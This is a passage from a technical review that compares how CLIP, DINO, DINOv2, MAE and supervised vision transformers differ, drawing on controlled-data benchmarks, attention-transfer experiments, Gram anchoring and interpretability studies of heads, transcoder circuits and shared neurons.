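| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (birds) | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

CLIP's lead on ImageNet disappears when the models are trained on the same data, but its lead of about 20 points in identifying car models remains. Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps to distinguish similar categories. Their results support this for cars and birds but not for flowers, where CLIP goes from 6.5 points ahead to 2 points behind once the data are matched. Perhaps this is because web captions name a car's make more often than a flower's species.

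The near-tie on ImageNet may not last with longer training. Each matched model processed 200 million images, counting repeats, which is about half as many as the released DINO (384 million) and one sixty-fourth as many as the released CLIP (12.8 billion).

To find out what each model responds to, the researchers collected image pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs similar only in CLIP tended to show the same type of object or contain the same written text, even if the style or setting differed. Pairs similar only in DINO tended to share colours or visual style. DINO's vectors also changed less with an object's orientation.

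The orientation finding fits the random flips in DINO's usual recipe. The colour finding is more surprising, since that recipe also distorts colours. One possible explanation is that captions rarely depend on an image's overall palette, so CLIP can discard it, while DINO has to tell images apart without captions.

Two small tests measured the difference. Among images that each showed a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP. Among simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. Average similarities are hard to compare across models, because one model may give higher values for any set of images. But both models gave higher similarities for letters and digits than for patterns, and the gap was almost twice as large in DINO. This supports the claim that CLIP separates written symbols better. The claim that DINO separates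 patterns better is based on a difference of 0.019 between the models.

Liu and colleagues then used each encoder in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, and tested it on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. They repeated the test with a second language model. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Encoder and language model | General | Reasoning | Documents and charts | Reading text | Average |
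|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vicuna-7B | 46.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| DINO, Vicuna-7B | 46.2 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| CLIP, Qwen2-7B | 57.9 | 47.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| DINO, Qwen2-7B | 54.0 | 47.6 | 39.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 |

CLIP was better at reading text with both language models, but its advantage was half as large with Qwen2 as with Vicuna. With Qwen2, CLIP was also better on general questions, which it had not been with Vicuna. What an encoder seems to contain therefore depends partly on the language model it is paired with. The averages are also too close to rank the objectives, since changes to CLIP itself lowered its average about as much as switching to DINO did. With Vicuna as the language model, the average fell to 40.8 when a sigmoid version replaced CLIP's loss, and to 40.5 when a frozen Vicuna replaced its text encoder.

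### Two billion web images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at a much larger scale in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained ViTs of 1 to 7 billion parameters with DINOv2 and with CLIP, using the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open dataset built to reproduce CLIP's results. They call the DINOv2 models Web-DINO. To test each encoder, they froze it and fed its image features to a language model, which was scored on 16 question-answering benchmarks.

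Web-DINO's average score rose steadily with model size, while CLIP's largely stopped rising after 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO had the higher average from 5 billion parameters up. CLIP did better on questions about text and charts, but its lead shrank as the models grew, and a 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO closed the gap after processing 8 billion images.

CLIP may have plateaued partly because Fan and colleagues did not adjust the training recipe for larger models. DINOv2 also uses more computation on the same number of images, because it processes many crops of each one. But the results show that a vision encoder can become useful to a language model without training on captions.

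To explain the improvement at reading, the researchers filtered the training images. A light filter kept the 50.3% of images that contained any text, and a heavy one kept the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. Every model in the table has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats.

| Model and images | Average | General | Knowledge | Vision-centric | Text and charts |
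|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all | 53.0 | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all | 50.8 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, any text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 |

With the heavy filter, Web-DINO learned from about 26 million different images, without captions, and read text and charts better than CLIP. Much of the apparent effect of language on reading can therefore come from the choice of training images. No CLIP model was trained on the filtered images, so captions might still help. Language also influenced the training data, because a vision-language model selected the images.

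Training on web images even made the self-supervised features more similar to those of language models. Using Wikipedia images and their captions, Fan and colleagues measured how closely the arrangement of the images in a vision model's features matched that of the captions in Llama 3.1's. Web-DINO matched more closely than the released DINOv2 of the same size. Training on more images improved the match further, and model size mattered less.

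MAE also did better than its reputation suggests. Fan and colleagues trained it on the same images, with 1 to 5 billion parameters. Its average score improved with size, and it beat Web-DINO on text and charts at every size, though it was weaker in the other categories. Reading depends on the exact position of thin strokes, and pixel reconstruction rewards a model for capturing that detail. The released MAE ViT-H, trained on ImageNet, had scored only 20.6 on text and charts, probably partly because ImageNet has few images with writing and partly because the model is smaller.

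Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, matched computation as well as images. They pretrained one encoder architecture on MetaCLIP data with four objectives, then trained each resulting encoder further together with a language model. Two of the objectives, Cap and CapPa, generate captions instead of matching them to images. Cap predicts each word from the earlier ones, while CapPa mostly predicts all words at once. The last row shows an encoder with no pretraining, so its joint training used the whole computing budget. For the other encoders, pretraining used 15% of that budget.

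| Pretraining | ImageNet probe (%) | Question answering, average | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, as in CLIP | 73.0 | 47.5 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Self-supervised, as in DINOv2 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| Cap | 72.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 53.3 |
| CapPa | 69.6 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 50.1 |
| None | | 49.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 |

The self-supervised encoder scored lowest on ImageNet before joint training but was the best at answering questions afterward. The ImageNet probe averaged the patch tokens, which may have put this encoder at a disadvantage because its image-level loss acts on the CLS token. On text and charts, the four objectives scored within half a point of each other. Joint training may have erased some of the differences between them, much as fine-tuning does in MAE, because Brown and colleagues let the encoder change during this stage, whereas Fan and colleagues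 froze it.

### Transferring only the attention patterns

These studies compare whole networks, so they can't show which part of a network benefits from pretraining. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) isolated attention in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. They gave the attention weights from a pretrained teacher network to a randomly initialized student, which then learned ImageNet classification from labels.

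In attention copy, both networks process the image. The student computes its own values $v_j$ but combines them with the teacher's attention weights:

$$o_i^{\text{student}} = \sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{teacher}}\, v_j^{\text{student}} .$$

The teacher thus determines which tokens exchange information, and the student has to learn what they exchange and how to process it. In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention weights, and a second loss pulls them towards the teacher's:

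$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} - \lambda \sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\;\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^{\text{teacher}} \log A_{ij}^{\text{student}} .$$

After training, the distilled student works without the teacher. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of both methods with that of training from scratch and fine-tuning all the teacher's weights. FLIP is a variant of CLIP.

| Teacher | From scratch | Copy | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
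|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-L | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| FLIP, ViT-L | 83.0 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-L | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 82.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Random weights, ViT-L | 83.0 | 72.7 | 76.3 | |

With MAE as the teacher, copying the attention gave 78% of the gain from fine-tuning, and distillation gave all of it. With MoCo v3 or DINO as the teacher, copying was slightly worse than training from scratch, and distillation gave less than half of the gain. Li, Tian and colleagues say that copying achieves most of the benefit for every pretraining method, but their figures support this only for MAE and FLIP.

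Attention collapse in the late layers of MoCo v3 and DINO might explain this, because collapsed maps contain less information about which patches belong together. Fine-tuning also improves these two models by only 1.0 and 0.7 points, so small variations between runs could change the shares considerably.

The student doesn't simply reproduce the teacher. Measured by CKA, its layers were no more similar to those of the fine-tuned MAE than a from-scratch network's layers were. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two make partly different mistakes.

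Li, Tian and colleagues infer that pretraining helps mainly by teaching the network how to route information between tokens, and that the pretrained features are often unnecessary. I think their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a student with enough labelled images can learn new features using the teacher's attention. The teacher computes that attention from queries and keys, which it derives from its own features. If a patch of a dog's ear attends to the rest of the dog, something in the teacher's tokens already links them. A ViT-L gives the student about 10 million attention values per image, which can encode the image's layout in detail. The experiment doesn't show that the teacher could have produced this information without good features.

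Attention from later layers was more useful than attention from early ones, and copying attention from only the last 15 of 24 layers worked almost as well as copying it from all of them. This is a little surprising for MAE, because its last layers partly specialise in reconstruction. The result suggests that the student can learn low-level features by itself but benefits from help in combining them.

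Distillation works less well when the data change. On iNaturalist 2017, fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained MAE reached 75.9%, compared with 69.3% for distillation and 49.7% for training from scratch. In object detection on COCO, distillation achieved only about 60% of the gain, even though that MAE had been pretrained on COCO images. The features therefore matter more in these settings.

Qin, Yang and colleagues tested attention transfer from 20 teachers in 11 model families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026). Seven families, including MAE, DINO and MoCo v3, improved the student. The other four, CLIP, BEiTv2, DINOv2 and DINOv2 with registers, made it worse than a student trained without a teacher. After 20 passes through ImageNet, a ViT-S reached 63.1% accuracy without a teacher, 75.1% with attention distilled from DINO and 61.7% with attention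 distilled from DINOv2.

Qin and colleagues trace the split between teachers that help and teachers that don't to architectural parts that the standard student lacks, such as DINOv2's learned scaling of each block's output and CLIP's extra normalisation before the first block. The objective doesn't explain the split, since SigLIP 2 succeeds as a teacher where CLIP fails. When they added the missing parts to the student with random weights, teachers from all four families helped. Without a teacher, the same parts lowered accuracy, so the parts alone don't explain the improvement.

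Qin and colleagues copy the weights that compute queries, keys and values, whereas the 2024 study copies the finished attention maps. A student given copied weights applies them to its own tokens. If those tokens have a different scale from the teacher's, the same weights produce different attention, so a mismatch in architecture is bound to matter. Copying the maps avoids this problem. Distillation works the same way in both papers, so its failure is better evidence that architecture matters than the copying results are.

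How closely a model's attention maps followed objects did not predict how well it worked as a teacher. When Qin and colleagues used the maps to locate objects, DINOv2 scored 69.8% and the supervised DeiT 51.6%, yet DeiT was a good teacher for the standard student and DINOv2 was a bad one.

### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

In a different kind of experiment, *DINOv3* (2025) changed a 6.7-billion-parameter model by adding one loss term late in its training. The model was first trained with DINOv2's combination of losses. Classification from the CLS token kept improving, but segmentation from the patch tokens began to decline after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

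After 200,000 training steps, the patches most similar to a given patch formed a clear region around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become similar to it too. The patch tokens had also moved closer to the CLS token. High-norm tokens were not the cause, because the model had registers and the patch norms stayed stable. The developers conclude that the image-level loss gradually came to dominate the masked-patch loss.

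The remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches. Let $X_S$ be a matrix whose rows are the student's patch tokens for one image, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same matrix for an earlier checkpoint, the Gram teacher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \rVert_F^2 .$$

Each entry of $X_S X_S^{\top}$ is the cosine similarity of two patches. Suppose a patch of lawn and a patch of dog had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier checkpoint and now have 0.6. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds $2\times 0.4^2 = 0.32$ to the loss. The vectors can change without affecting the loss if their similarities stay the same, as when all of them are rotated in the same way.

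The developers added the term after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. It improved further when they ran the Gram teacher on the image at twice the resolution and shrank its output to the student's grid. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, segmentation on ADE20K and depth-estimation error on NYU, a dataset of indoor scenes.

| Gram teacher | Teacher's resolution | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation | Depth error |
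|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| from step 200,000 | normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| from step 200,000 | double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| from step 100,000 | double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, as expected if its patch similarities had already degraded. The recovery of the patch similarities is unsurprising because the term trains them directly. The gains in segmentation and depth are more informative because neither task was part of the loss. Classification hardly changed, so the organisation of the patch tokens can change a great deal while the CLS token remains almost equally useful.

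The smaller DINOv3 models did not use Gram anchoring in their own training. They learned from the finished large model, and the developers saw no decline in patch quality to correct. The strong positional effect that Yu and colleagues found in the Base and Large models therefore can't be a direct effect of Gram anchoring, although the models could have inherited it from the teacher.

### Adding the masked-patch loss at four model sizes

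In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate another part of the DINOv2 recipe, iBOT's masked-patch loss. They trained DINO with and without this loss for 300 passes over ImageNet-1K, using ViT-S, B, L and H with 16-pixel patches. Models of the same size differed only in the loss and the masking it requires.

The masked-patch loss improved classification, segmentation and detection at every model size, but its effect on local information varied with size. In the two smaller models, it made patches harder to match between a crop and the full image and worsened object tracking in video. In the two larger models, matching was as good or better, and tracking improved slightly.

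The loss had the opposite effect on information about a patch's appearance. Weng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict six kinds of description, including average colour, edge directions and texture. The loss changed the probes' scores little in the smaller models, but lowered all six in the last layer of the larger ones. A patch can therefore become easier to match while its colours and textures become harder to predict with a linear probe. Testing only one model size would have been misleading, because the loss weakened matching and largely preserved appearance information in ViT-B but did nearly the reverse in ViT-L.

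Weng and colleagues also tried Gram anchoring, which preserves the similarities between patches, with a teacher trained without the masked-patch loss. This substantially improved matching in ViT-B. In ViT-L, it made appearance easier to read from the deep layers but did not consistently improve matching.

### What nobody has trained yet

Nobody appears to have trained models with all four objectives (class labels, captions, self-distillation and masked autoencoding) on one large dataset. Fan and colleagues come closest, with all but class labels. Brown and colleagues leave out both class labels and masked autoencoding. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) compares DINOv2-style training, masked autoencoding and two other methods, all self-supervised.

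*Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compares four families of objectives, using ViT-B/16 encoders to grade the clarity of gemstones. Linear probes worked better on the supervised and contrastive encoders, while MAE's information was easier to recover with nonlinear probes. The encoders share an architecture, but their pretraining data may still differ.

Part of the difficulty is finding images with both captions and reliable class labels. Web images lack the labels, and ImageNet lacks the captions. An experiment could generate the missing captions or derive classes from existing captions, but either would make the two kinds of supervision less independent. Weng and colleagues' results also suggest that the experiment would need more than one model size.

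The studies on matched web images mostly measure task performance and don't report attention distance, offset heads, high-norm tokens or positional effects. Liu and colleagues' two models would be an easy place to start, because measuring these properties needs no further training. At Base size, released CLIP models have high-norm tokens, while DINO does not. If the matched CLIP model had them too, the difference in training images could no longer explain this contrast.

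## Attention heads, sparse features and circuits compared across models

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's output in terms of its individual parts, such as a single attention head. Many of its methods for ViTs began with CLIP, whose text encoder can be used to describe a vector in words. DINO and MAE have no text encoder, and even a method that doesn't need one may not find the same kind of structure in them. Nearly all the comparisons below use released models, so the models again differ in training data as well as objective.

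### CLIP's output as a sum over heads

Every block adds its result to the residual stream, so the final CLS vector is a sum of contributions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write CLIP's image vector as

$$u = P z^{0}_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} P m_l, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1} .$$

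Here $P$ projects into the space CLIP's images and captions share, and $m_l$ is what the MLP of layer $l$ adds to the CLS token. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is the contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$. It depends on the CLS token's attention to that token, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, and on the head's combined value and output matrix, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$. Summing $c$ over tokens gives one vector per head, and summing it over heads and layers gives one vector per patch.

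Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean-ablation). Mean-ablating all the MLP terms of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 lowered its zero-shot accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating the early attention layers also had little effect, but accuracy collapsed when the ablation included the last four. The 64 heads in those four layers directly contribute most of the output. The test doesn't measure indirect effects, such as an early layer supplying information that a late head uses.

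The TextSpan algorithm labels each head with text descriptions. It starts from 3,498 image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT, and converts each into a direction with CLIP's text encoder. It then picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's outputs across images, removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

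With 60 descriptions per head, keeping only the labelled directions gave an accuracy of 72.77%. In some heads the top descriptions share a theme, such as shapes, colours, counting or places. The list for the shape head begins with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Many heads have no clear theme, perhaps because the pool of descriptions lacks the right one.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the head labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Classifiers tend to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. If the labels are right, ablating the heads labelled "location" should reduce this error. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three OpenCLIP models on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The middle row gives the best result from five trials of ablating ten random heads.

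| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Random heads | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The location heads did best in every model, although in ViT-B/16 the best random trial achieved more than half of the gain. The evidence for the labels is strongest in ViT-L/14.

CLIP models also differ in how entangled their heads' properties are. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) scored this for six models using TextSpan. The two ViT-L/14 models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the four Base models scored between 0.44 and 0.54. Training data mattered too, since ViT-B/32 scored 0.44 with OpenAI's data and 0.52 with DataComp. A difference between one CLIP model and one DINO model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of their objectives.

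### Labelling heads in DINO and supervised ViTs

Because of the residual connections, CLIP's image representation can be written as a sum of contributions from its layers, and a similar sum exists for any ViT. Labelling those contributions with text depends on CLIP's training, which puts images and text in one space. A supervised ViT has only a vector for each class to use as a label, and DINO's outputs have no names.

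Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, solve this by translating each contribution into CLIP's space. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of component $i$ (a head or an MLP) in, say, DINO. They train a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

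$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[1-\cos\Bigl(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; u_{\text{CLIP}}\Bigr)\Bigr] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\rVert_F .$$

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. A rotation preserves lengths, so if a head's output varies more with shape than with texture, it should still do so after translation. Without this term, training could stretch a minor direction until it looked like the head's main role.

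The translation can be checked on DeiT, a supervised ViT, because its own class vectors can label its components without CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues listed the ten best-fitting ImageNet classes for each component, once with DeiT's class vectors and once after translation. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly. The figure was 15.5% without the second term and 8% with one shared map for all components. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would share 1% of their names on average. The translation preserves some of each component's role, but more than four in five names change, although some of the new names are close to the old ones. The same check isn't possible for DINO, which has no class vectors.

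Components have less distinct roles than the best examples from CLIP suggest. Several often respond to the same property, and a single component may respond to more than one. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore rank components for each property instead of giving each component a single label. For "pattern", they take the directions of phrases such as "striped pattern" and measure how closely a component's contribution along those directions follows the whole network's.

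They compared these rankings with others based on CLIP's output for the same images. For location, the rank correlation was 0.82 in DeiT, 0.83 in DINO and 0.86 in DINOv2. For shape, it was 0.76, 0.71 and 0.51, in the same order. Both rankings use the translated vectors, so their agreement can't show that the translation is right.

Image searches offer more independent evidence, because the researchers used the rankings to choose components but compared images in the model's original space. Given a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards and the "fabric" components retrieved other bags of similar glossy material. A ViT can thus have specialised components even if it was trained without text.

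The Waterbirds test also works on other models. The next table shows percentage accuracy before and after ablating the ten components most specific to location.

| Model | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 98.5 → 97.1 |
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.6 | 92.0 → 81.4 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 98.5 → 94.4 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 99.4 → 98.9 |

In all four models, accuracy rose where the background was misleading and fell where it was helpful, as expected if the components carry information about the background. A general improvement from removing noise would not have produced the losses in the right-hand column. DINOv2 had little room to improve, so its small gain doesn't mean its location components are harder to find.

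When Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated the direct contributions of whole layers, starting from the last, the models split by training data rather than objective. ImageNet accuracy dropped to zero after a few layers in CLIP and DINOv2, but in DINO and DeiT it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were gone. DINO and DeiT were trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger collections. The objective is a poor explanation for this split, because DINO's objective is far closer to DINOv2's than to DeiT's. Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that the last four layers produce CLIP's output may therefore not apply to ViTs trained on ImageNet.

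Neither study includes MAE. Its representation could still be decomposed as a sum, using the average of its patch tokens instead of its untrained CLS token. Translating the parts into CLIP's space might be harder. Vanyan and colleagues found that a few high-variance dimensions dominate distances between MAE's tokens, and a near-rotation would preserve that imbalance.

### Circuits from cross-layer transcoders

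Attention heads are convenient units to study because they are built into the architecture, but one head can mix several properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is used to find finer units by rewriting an activation as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as fur or wheels. But an SAE covers only one layer and doesn't show how its features lead to those of later layers.

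Cross-layer transcoders, which come from research on language models, are meant to fill this gap. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained them for CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT-B/16. A transcoder imitates the network's MLPs. If $x^l$ is the input to the MLP of layer $l$ and $\hat{y}^l$ is the transcoder's estimate of that MLP's output, then

$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}\, z^{l'} .$$

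The function $\phi$ sets small values to zero, so only a few of the 6,144 features per layer are active at a time. Training minimises the squared error between the estimated and true MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. A feature in layer 3 can contribute directly to the estimates for layers 3 to 12, which lets researchers trace its influence across layers.

The learned weights define a connection between any feature $s$ and a later feature $t$:

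$$w_{s\to t} = \Bigl\langle \sum_{l\in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Bigr\rangle, \qquad \hat{w}_{s\to t} = \Pr(a_s>0,\,a_t>0)\; w_{s\to t} .$$

The first quantity is large if what $s$ writes into the layers between the two features, $L_{st}$, points in the direction that activates $t$. It can also be large for two features that are almost never active together, so the second quantity multiplies it by the probability that both are active ($a$ denotes a feature's activation). For example, a raw weight of 2 between features that are both active in 1% of cases becomes 0.02, which ranks below the 0.1 from a raw weight of 0.5 between features that are both active in 20% of cases.

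Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph of features a global concept circuit and describe it as independent of the input. The raw weights are independent of the input, but the probabilities come from a dataset, so different images could change the ranking.

An experiment on 50 random ImageNet classes tested whether these connections matter. For each class, the ten earlier features with the strongest connections in its circuit were mean-ablated. The table gives mean accuracy, with the last three columns showing results when the ten features are chosen by raw weight, by how often features are active together, and by the combined measure, respectively.

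| Model | No ablation | Random features | Raw weight | Co-activation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined measure picked out the most important features in all three models, so the method carries over to that extent. Ablating these features lowered accuracy by 0.38 in CLIP, 0.26 in the supervised ViT and 0.14 in DINO. This could mean that CLIP depends most on a few features, but it could also reflect how the transcoders were tuned. Chen and colleagues chose the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty on a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and used the same settings for the others. If the transcoder imitates CLIP's MLPs more accurately than DINO's, its features will capture more of what CLIP computes, and ablating them will lower accuracy more.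 Reconstruction accuracy for each model would help to rule this out.

Removing ten random features also had an odd effect: it raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 but lowered the other two models' accuracy by 0.03 and 0.04. The paper calls the effect of random ablation minimal and doesn't explain the rise. Small differences in this table are hard to trust when the baseline can move by 0.06, but the drop to 0.22 is far too large to dismiss.

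Chen and colleagues then added up the connections between each pair of layers. CLIP's strongest connections were among the deep layers, which Chen and colleagues link to its ability to generalise. DINO's were between shallow and middle layers, which they link to its strength in dense prediction. The supervised ViT's were mostly between neighbouring layers, which they link to abstract concepts developing early, such as a "cat" feature in layer 8.

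No experiment has tested these links, and two of them fit poorly with earlier results. Walmer and colleagues found that DINO separates classes earlier in the network than the supervised model does, and that CLIP matches keypoints slightly better than DINO, although keypoint matching depends on local detail. The three models also differ in training data. A transcoder covers only the MLPs, so the graph largely omits connections that run through attention.

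The same transcoders can also describe the circuit behind a single prediction. For one image, the strength of a connection between two features is the source feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the target feature with respect to it. To test a circuit, the researchers kept its features, mean-ablated all the others, and measured how much of the class score remained. Transcoder circuits preserved more of the score than SAE circuits of the same size in CLIP, DINO and the supervised ViT, though this result compares the tools rather than the training objectives. The comparison again leaves out MAE.

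### Separating content from position in attention

Transcoders reveal little about attention. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines it directly, to find out whether a query and a key match because of what the two patches show or because of where they are. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images to compare a supervised ViT-B/16 with a DINOv2-B/14 that has registers.

The first step splits the token at position $p$ of image $x$ into three parts:

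$$z^{(p)}(x) = \mu + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{con}}^{(p)}(x) .$$

The first part is the average over all images and positions, the second is the difference between the average at position $p$ and that overall average, and the third is the remainder. If one coordinate averages 3 overall and 5 in the top-left corner, and is 6 in that corner of one photograph, its three parts there are 3, 2 and 1.

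The second step looks at the score between a query and a key, $z_i^{\top} W z_j$, where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition splits $W$ into up to 64 modes:

$$W = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^{\top} .$$

Each mode's contribution to the score depends on how strongly the query points along $u_m$ and the key along $v_m$. Since every token has three parts, this contribution can be divided among pairs of parts. A content-content interaction might connect an animal's ear to its snout wherever they appear. A position-position interaction might make the left of the image attend to the right whatever the picture shows. Content-position interactions pair one token's content with another's position.

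In both models, content-content interactions had the most energy (the squared size of their contribution), followed by content-position interactions. Both models also had specialised heads and modes, which suggests that this specialisation doesn't depend on the objective. DINOv2 had more energy in content-position interactions than the other model in every layer, and its attention was spread over more modes.

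The positional parts differed more visibly. When reduced to three dimensions, DINOv2's formed a sheet that preserved the grid of patches at every depth, while the supervised model's sheet had shrunk to nearly a line by layer 5. Linear probe results were partly consistent with this. The probes predicted position more accurately from DINOv2 in layers 5 to 8, but accuracy was about 20% in both models by the last layers.

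The study validates its split by showing that a linear probe can't recover position from the content part. This result is guaranteed, because subtracting the average at each position leaves every position with an average of zero, so a linear classifier trained on that data has nothing to separate them by. Position could still affect the content part in other ways, for example if tokens vary more in the centre than at the edges. "Content" also includes everything that changes from image to image, such as brightness and texture, so a large content share isn't proof of semantic processing.

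An interaction can also have high energy without affecting the attention weights. If the key's part is the overall average $\mu$, the interaction adds the same amount to a query's score with every key, and the softmax cancels it. This problem is limited to interactions that involve the average, so it doesn't affect the comparison between content and position.

The dominance of content can be consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that position dominates DINOv2's keys, because a positional key can match a query's content. The new study counts such a match as a content-position interaction, the kind that is stronger in DINOv2.

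The paper attributes DINOv2's positional structure to self-supervision and proposes that this structure underlies the model's better perception of whole shapes. Comparing two models can't establish the first claim, because DINOv2 also differs from the supervised ViT in data, patch size and registers. Its masked-patch loss is also a more specific possible cause than self-supervision in general. Applying the method to DINO and iBOT, which share their training data, would help isolate the effect of that loss. Adding MAE would be equally informative, since its keys are strongly positional. Testing the claim about shapes would require disturbing the positional part and measuring shape recognition.

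### Neurons that match across models

The methods so far compare summaries of separate models. Another approach searches for the same feature in several models at once. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) does this with single neurons and is the only study in this group that clearly includes MAE. Its other discriminative models are a DINO ViT and three ResNet-50 networks, one each trained with class labels, CLIP and DINO.

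The procedure generates 1,600 images with a generative adversarial network (GAN) and records where in each image every neuron is active. It enlarges the activation maps to a common size and correlates neurons from different models across all images and positions. Two neurons match if each is among the other's five most correlated neurons. If a GAN neuron has a match in every other model, it and its matches count as one Rosetta neuron. The procedure then merges near-duplicates into concepts.

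Typically, about 50 concepts per dataset had a match in every model, including object parts, outlines and the colour red. That is very few compared with the 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden neurons in the MLPs of a ViT-B, but the matching requirement is strict and would exclude a feature that one model spreads over several neurons.

The count also lacks a baseline. The most strongly correlated pair of neurons between any two networks will always be mutual nearest neighbours, so even unrelated networks would produce some matches. The paper also acknowledges that correlation can mislead. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" neurons of two models were active where the tongue would normally be.

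Because the supervised and CLIP models are ResNets, the study can't compare all four objectives within one architecture. It shows that two ViTs, one trained by reconstruction and the other by self-distillation, can develop neurons for some of the same things. The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, but *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since reported Rosetta neurons shared by diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP ViTs, in four pairs of increasing size.

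### A shared dictionary

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, build the matching into training. They train a single dictionary for the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and decoder $D^{(i)}$, but all three share the list of features. At every step, the procedure picks one model at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all the models from the result:

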